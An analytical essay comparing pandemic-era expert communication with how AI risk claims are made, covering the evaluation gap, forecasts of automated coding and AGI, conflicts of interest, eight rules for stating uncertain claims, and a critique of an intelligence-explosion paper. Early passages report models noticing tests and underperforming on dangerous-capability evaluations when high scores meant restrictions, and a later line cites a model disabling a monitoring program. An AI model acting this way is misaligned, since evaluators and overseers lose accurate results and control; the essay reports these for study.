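Epidemiologists argued about how to weigh trials against other evidence, but they mostly agreed on what a good trial looked like. AI researchers are still working out how to test for danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave once the public uses it. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer scored about as well as before on standard tests, but their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice.

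Unlike a virus, an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested. During one test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A test that finds nothing dangerous is therefore weak reassurance. An official who says that testers found "no evidence" of a dangerous ability could mislead people in much the same way as the WHO's tweet of 14 January 2020, which reported "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission.

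Unlike epidemiologists studying lockdowns, AI researchers can run identical copies of a system thousands of times and change one thing at a time. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, which showed that it had not learned the goal they intended. On narrow questions like this, the evidence can be much better than most evidence on lockdowns, but it is hard to infer from such a result how a future system will behave in the outside world.

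### Agreement among experts

At the Delhi meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that AI scientists agree less than climate scientists do about the future and about how to read the existing evidence. They disagree, for example, about when advanced AI will arrive.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's dates below come from an article on the trade news site AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), and the rest from the Forecasting Research Institute.

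| Who | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | Automated coder | Mid-2030 (previously early 2032) |
| Superforecasters | 80 per cent success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| AI experts | Same | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI experts | Same | 2050 |

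The two groups disagree by less than the 22 years between the first and last rows, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much harder target than automated coding. The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. AI could take over programming in 2028 and still fall short of this for decades. On the eight-hour software tasks, which are closer to what AI Futures forecasts, the institute's panel gave dates similar to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's.

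The date of 2050 also assumes that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40 per cent. The chance by 2065 is 60 per cent, so AGI becomes more likely than not at some point between those years. The 40 and 60 per cent figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers.

The main dispute is about what happens after AI can do most programming. If it can also speed up AI research, AGI might follow quickly. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where people disagreed most about this. Some think automated AI research would transform the economy, and others are sceptical, even when both accept the same measurements of what AI can do now.

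Experts disagree even more widely about loss of control. Some of those whom Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Yet the Singapore Consensus reflects broad agreement on what researchers should study next. In the autumn of 2020, by contrast, most epidemiologists' estimates of the virus's fatality rate were within a factor of a few of each other, but they fought bitterly over lockdowns. The AI agreement is less impressive than it looks, because endorsing a research agenda commits people to little, and people who come to a safety meeting already think safety research is worthwhile. But it does show that experts can agree on a recommendation without agreeing on the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent.

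People who warn about AI also can't claim that most experts are gloomy. In the institute's survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Someone can expect a positive effect and still fear a small chance of disaster.

### Official authority

AI has no equivalent of the WHO or SAGE. The nearest thing is the UN's 40-member scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) called the panel's July preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. A full report is to follow in 2027.

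The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the Singapore Consensus recommends which policy governments should adopt. Their advice is mostly what Birch calls "normatively light" and leaves the value judgments to politicians. The panel also states that its members need not endorse every point and that its findings will need revision. SAGE's early minutes would have been better if they had included both statements.

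The publicity was less careful. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had told the Delhi meeting that "science informs, but humans decide". Yet in July the headline of UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) made a preliminary report sound final.

The AI panels have less power than the WHO, so they do less damage when they are wrong. The WHO's denial that the virus was airborne could affect what nurses wore, whereas none of the AI panels has that kind of influence over a company's safety rules. But this also means that no official has a clear duty to raise an alarm about AI, as Tedros had with the virus in January 2020.

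The three documents also share contributors. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and several other people worked on two of the three. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones would be.

### Who employs the experts and who gives the warnings

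Most of the scientists who advised governments on COVID-19 worked for universities or public bodies. In AI, the companies that build the most capable systems know the most about them, including what data they were trained on and what went wrong in testing. Some of the companies' internal systems are more capable than anything they have released. *AI explained*, from the UN information office UNRIC, notes that the companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

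Outside researchers depend on what AI companies choose to share about their closed systems, much as the WHO depended on what Beijing chose to share in January 2020. Researchers in London worked around that by estimating the size of the outbreak from three infected travellers who had left Wuhan. AI researchers have a partial equivalent in open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed systems, so outsiders can study roughly what the leading companies had some months earlier.

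Like AI developers, vaccine makers tested their own products, but they could not sell them until a regulator had reviewed the data. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, at the start of 2026 there was no established way to check, before an AI system was released, whether its developer was right to decide that the risks were acceptable.

Many of the people who warn about AI also have a stake in it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, and led an early investment round in Anthropic. He contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei.

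It is hard to say which way these interests push. An executive who calls his product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors. His warning also invites regulation, which may burden his firm but hurt small rivals more. An employee who gives such a warning may be risking a job. Charities that study extreme risks depend on donors who take those risks seriously. Sceptics can have interests too, since a company that wants no new rules benefits when experts dismiss the danger.

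The closest pandemic parallel is the dispute over the virus's origin, where the people best able to judge whether a laboratory accident was to blame worked in the field under suspicion. Readers of Peter Daszak's letter to *The Lancet* needed to know about his link to the Wuhan institute, although the link did not make the letter false. The same applies to a warning from someone who owns shares in an AI company. Readers can then put more weight on claims that outsiders can check, such as a test result on a model that anyone can download.

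### Which pandemic lessons survive

The distinction between findings, recommendations and policies matters at least as much for AI as it did for COVID-19. "This model disabled a monitoring program in a test" is a finding, while "companies should stop training larger models" is a recommendation that depends on how one weighs a possible disaster against lost benefits. Someone can accept the finding and reject the recommendation without misunderstanding the science.

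As in the pandemic, officials should look for evidence instead of waiting for it. For AI, that would mean compulsory incident reports and access for independent testers. Neither depends on knowing the probability of extinction. Expensive measures are harder to justify for AI than they were in March 2020, when modellers could at least show that, under a wide range of assumptions, hospitals would run out of beds.

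Undeclared interests and silent dissent are bigger problems in AI than in pandemic science, because so many AI experts work for a few companies. If employees fear for their jobs, their agreement is weak evidence, whether they agree that a system is safe or that it is dangerous.

Deferring to experts is harder to justify on AI safety than it was during the pandemic. In 2020, a person with no time to study the evidence could reasonably accept most of what epidemiologists said about how the virus spread, and expect the worst mistakes to come to light within months. A person deciding whom to believe about AI in 2027 can look up what each expert predicted for 2026, but the accuracy of those predictions is weak evidence of who is right about extinction. Experts who want the public to act on that risk therefore have to give reasons that people outside the field can follow and dispute.

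## How to state an AI risk claim that is uncertain and may change

Pandemic officials lost credibility through mistakes that anyone warning the public about AI could repeat. Eight rules would guard against most of these mistakes, though each rule has a drawback.

1. Put findings, forecasts and recommendations in separate sentences. When schools closed on only one side of the Irish border, parents could not tell whether the two governments' advisers disagreed about facts or values. Separate sentences take more space, and a journalist may still quote only the recommendation.
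2. Say how confident you are and why. SAGE seldom did. People trust a claim less when they learn that the evidence is poor, so an honest label loses some support.
3. Say in advance what would change the claim. The CDC's return to masks for vaccinated people in July 2021 would have looked less like a reversal if the agency had said in May what kind of outbreak would bring them back. The cost is that critics will hold you to your test, even if you chose it badly.
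4. Publish revisions with the reasons. The CDC released the data behind that change three days late. A public list of revisions is also a list of your errors, and *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that organisations which have been wrong before meet more suspicion.
5. Never shade a claim to steer behaviour, as Jerome Adams seemed to do over masks. Sometimes people will then do what you hoped they wouldn't. The same review advises communicators to aim for a specific outcome, such as moving people into careers that reduce AI risk. That is legitimate, as long as the probability they quote is the same for every audience.
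6. Report disagreement, including your own side's private doubts, which the authors of the 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper on the virus's origin kept out of print. Listeners find experts who disagree harder to use than a single view, and may simply pick the one they like.
7. Disclose interests, as Peter Daszak did not in *The Lancet*. Some readers will then dismiss a true claim because of who made it.
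8. Warn before you have proof if a needless precaution would cost far less than a missed disaster. Nancy Messonnier did this in February 2020. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, like the one over the 2009 flu, and people may listen less the next time.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI breaks several of these rules, mostly on purpose. It says that reducing this risk "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. That is a recommendation, and it assumes the finding it rests on. The statement gives no probability, date or evidence, and does not describe how AI might kill everyone.

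DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might overcome this. It probably did, because someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign beside someone who put it at 50. The public learned that many leading researchers were willing to be named, but could not tell how likely any of them thought extinction was. The statement has never needed a correction, but only because it was too vague for later evidence to contradict.

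The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) claimed more than the signatories had signed. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the statement compares only priorities. A small risk of extinction could deserve the same priority as a larger risk of a war that most people would survive. The release also described the coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish that.

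The press release did better at disclosing the signatories' interests. It named the heads of the leading AI companies among them and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Readers could therefore ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy, the question in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023).

### The *International AI Safety Report* and a system card

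The *International AI Safety Report 2026* follows far more of the rules. It leaves policy to governments, and Bengio, its chair, has tried to keep his own recommendations out of it. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, but he said this as a researcher, not as chair. The report's team also published an interim update in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

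Bengio and colleagues use numbers to report the disagreement over whether AI will speed up its own development. They cite METR's pilot survey, which asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster said 8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues also list what nobody knows, such as how much human oversight automated research will need.

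Their projections are specific enough to be proved wrong. They wrote that if the length of software tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time kept doubling every seven months, it would reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Judging by METR's May 2026 figure, the projected pace was probably too slow.

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has developed four scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, progress stalls, and AI still needs a lot of human help with longer tasks. In another, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The report calls all four "plausible" but gives none a probability. This is a weakness, because a minister who thinks "plausible" means 5 per cent will plan very differently from one who thinks it means 40 per cent.

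A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. According to the card, the model fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This finding compares the model with humans, and it is unflattering information that people outside the company could not have discovered.

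OpenAI chose the tasks and marked the results, and the public can learn little about risk from a score like this unless the company set a threshold beforehand. Chan and colleagues also report the finding in less detail. They write that the model fails "some" of the tasks, so their readers can't tell whether it failed 2% of them or 90%.

### The intelligence explosion paper

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published their paper on 28 September 2026. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Better AI does more of the research, which produces still better AI.

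Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on *r*, which compares how fast research effort grows with how fast new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Their most quoted figure depends on *r*. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and assume that each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

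The central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals in an endnote are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1. If *r* were 0.73 and the paper's other assumptions held, each doubling would take about 21 per cent longer than the last and there would be no explosion.

Chan and colleagues are open about most of this. They describe four things that could slow the loop, call the evidence "mixed", and say they have no direct evidence on some points, such as delays from long training runs. They explain that existing estimates of *r* may be too high because they come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and they give reasons why *r* might be higher. They put the policy advice in its own part of the paper and list the data that would settle the open questions, much of which only the companies hold.

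The paper gives no overall probability of an intelligence explosion and doesn't say what result would justify withdrawing its warning. The abstract also overstates the evidence. It says that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years", but the main text relies on "tentative extrapolations" to forecast that AI will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

That forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. According to an endnote, task lengths at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three. Over the 30 months from January 2026 to mid-2028, the faster rate multiplies task length by about 1,000 and the slower rate by about 20. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, had used the slower rate for its projection in February. The endnote does not mention this, so someone who read both documents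 might think the evidence had changed more than it had.

The paper could also have said more about dissent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues cite Ord in an endnote for his discussion of that time but don't mention this result. The result doesn't refute them, since progress could become ten times faster without heading for infinity.

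The paper lists each author's employer, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the authors from those three companies signed in a personal capacity, so their employers did not endorse the paper. These details do not show which authors own shares.

### Rewriting a vague warning

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). One reader may take "meaningful" as 2 per cent and another as 30, and "the very near term" could be one year or five.

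A narrower warning is easier to rewrite from published evidence. Suppose a research group wants to announce in February 2026 that "AI will soon be improving itself, and nobody is ready". Following the rules, it might publish this instead:

| Part | Wording, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Before 2030, AI will make as much progress in some two-year period as it made from 2018 to 2024. |
| Probability | 8 to 20 per cent, with low confidence. These are the medians for superforecasters and AI forecasting experts in a survey of 18 people about "the next few years". |
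| Evidence | Software task lengths have doubled about every seven months. AI agents beat people at two-hour research engineering tasks but succeed less often at eight-hour ones. Nobody knows how much this speeds up research as a whole. |
| Value premise | Being unprepared would be much worse than making companies write reports that nobody turns out to need. |
| Recommendation | Companies should tell governments how much of their AI research AI does. |
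| What would change it | Up, if by the end of 2026 AI regularly completes research tasks that take people days. Down, if it still can't match people at eight-hour tasks, or if task lengths take more than a year to double. |

The forecast still needs a measure of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) warns that there is no agreed measure even of how far AI has automated AI research, so the group has to choose its own. One candidate is the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues report that this has been falling about threefold a year, though the data are also consistent with twofold or sixfold. If three years' progress happened in one, the computing power needed would fall 27-fold, a change large enough to recognise despite that uncertainty. But this measures only efficiency, and would miss AI learning to do research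 tasks it could not do before.

By September, the condition for raising the estimate seems to have been met. GovAI, the institute where Chan works, summarised the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which reports that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

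METR's survey helps with how far to move. In a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent. Going from 8 to 18 per cent multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Completing tasks that take days is weaker evidence than that, and the companies are describing their own systems, so the group might multiply the odds by 1.5. The lower figure then rises from 8 to about 12 per cent and the upper one from 20 to about 27. The group could publish this notice above the original:

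> *Revised, September 2026.* We have raised our probability from 8–20 per cent to 12–27 per cent. OpenAI reports that its AI systems routinely do research tasks that take people days, which we said in February would raise our estimate. We did not raise it further because no outsider has checked the companies' figures, and because OpenAI's newest model still fails some debugging tasks that its researchers can do. We still recommend reporting, and now think independent auditors should check the reports. We will lower the estimate if data show that the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs.

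Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible if experiments had to grow in that way. Nobody yet knows whether they have to.

This example was written with hindsight. A real group in February might have chosen a test that nobody ran, or one that AI passed in March without changing anyone's mind. The group would then have to explain why it was replacing the test, and critics could fairly ask whether it was avoiding an unwelcome result. The factor of 1.5 is also a judgment. A factor of 2.5 would have given a range of about 18 to 38 per cent, so the group should publish the factor along with the result.

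### Whether hedged warnings get ignored

A warning full of qualifications can still get wide coverage. The 2026 paper has pages of caveats, and news outlets in several countries reported it within days. Its famous authors no doubt helped, and coverage does not guarantee government action. Many campaigners think such a warning will reach nobody, and the 2023 statement, a single sentence that became famous, supports their view.

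The omission of caveats from headlines is more worrying. The South Korean newspaper headline for 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, linked an intelligence explosion directly to human extinction, although the article's first paragraph makes clear that the paper mentions extinction as the extreme end of a range of outcomes. The Chinese headline of 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* included the claim that a year's progress might take only five weeks, but the conditions appeared only in the text below.

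An American headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026, Axios), changed the warning's meaning more subtly. The paper says the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins. AI already helps to improve AI, so a reader of the headline could conclude that the window is closing now.

Writers can make caveats harder to remove by putting them in the sentence most likely to be quoted, such as "if AI takes over all AI research and nothing else slows it down, a year's progress might take five weeks". This only partly solves the problem, since Chan and colleagues did put their conditions in the same sentence as the tenfold speed-up. They could also have issued a press release with those conditions in the headline.

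### Whether opponents exploit admitted doubt

A company that dislikes compulsory reporting can accurately quote Chan and colleagues' admission that they lack direct evidence on training runs.

Hiding doubt only postpones the damage. When the *Nature Medicine* authors' private messages came out in 2023, they did more damage than a sentence about laboratory accidents would have done in the 2020 paper. In the experiments on admitting uncertainty, officials who had sounded sure also lost more trust after a correction than those who had admitted doubt.

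The better defence is to show which recommendations still make sense despite the uncertainty. If *r* is below 1, there will be no software-driven explosion, but governments would need the companies' data to find that out. Uncertainty about *r* is therefore a reason for the reports, even when an opponent raises it as an objection. This argument does not work for expensive measures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how fast companies may increase AI's capabilities. Such a limit is much harder to justify if *r* may be below 1, and its supporters should admit that.

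### Whether invented probabilities mislead

The figure "12 to 27 per cent" looks like a measurement, but it comes from 18 people's opinions and a guess about how much new evidence should count. Readers may remember the number and forget where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of unprecedented events also applies to this figure.

Leaving the number out does not solve this, because readers then supply their own, as they do when they read "plausible" or "meaningful". A writer can reduce the harm by saying whose opinion the number is and how many people gave it, and by reporting the two groups' figures separately instead of averaging them into a figure neither group holds.

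Sometimes there is no basis even for that, and the writer should say so and give the threshold instead. A group might write: "We can't estimate the chance of losing control of AI. We think it is above 1 in 1,000, which is enough to justify compulsory incident reports, but we do not claim it is high enough to justify a halt." That commits the group to much less than a percentage would, and a critic who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 can see which claim to dispute.
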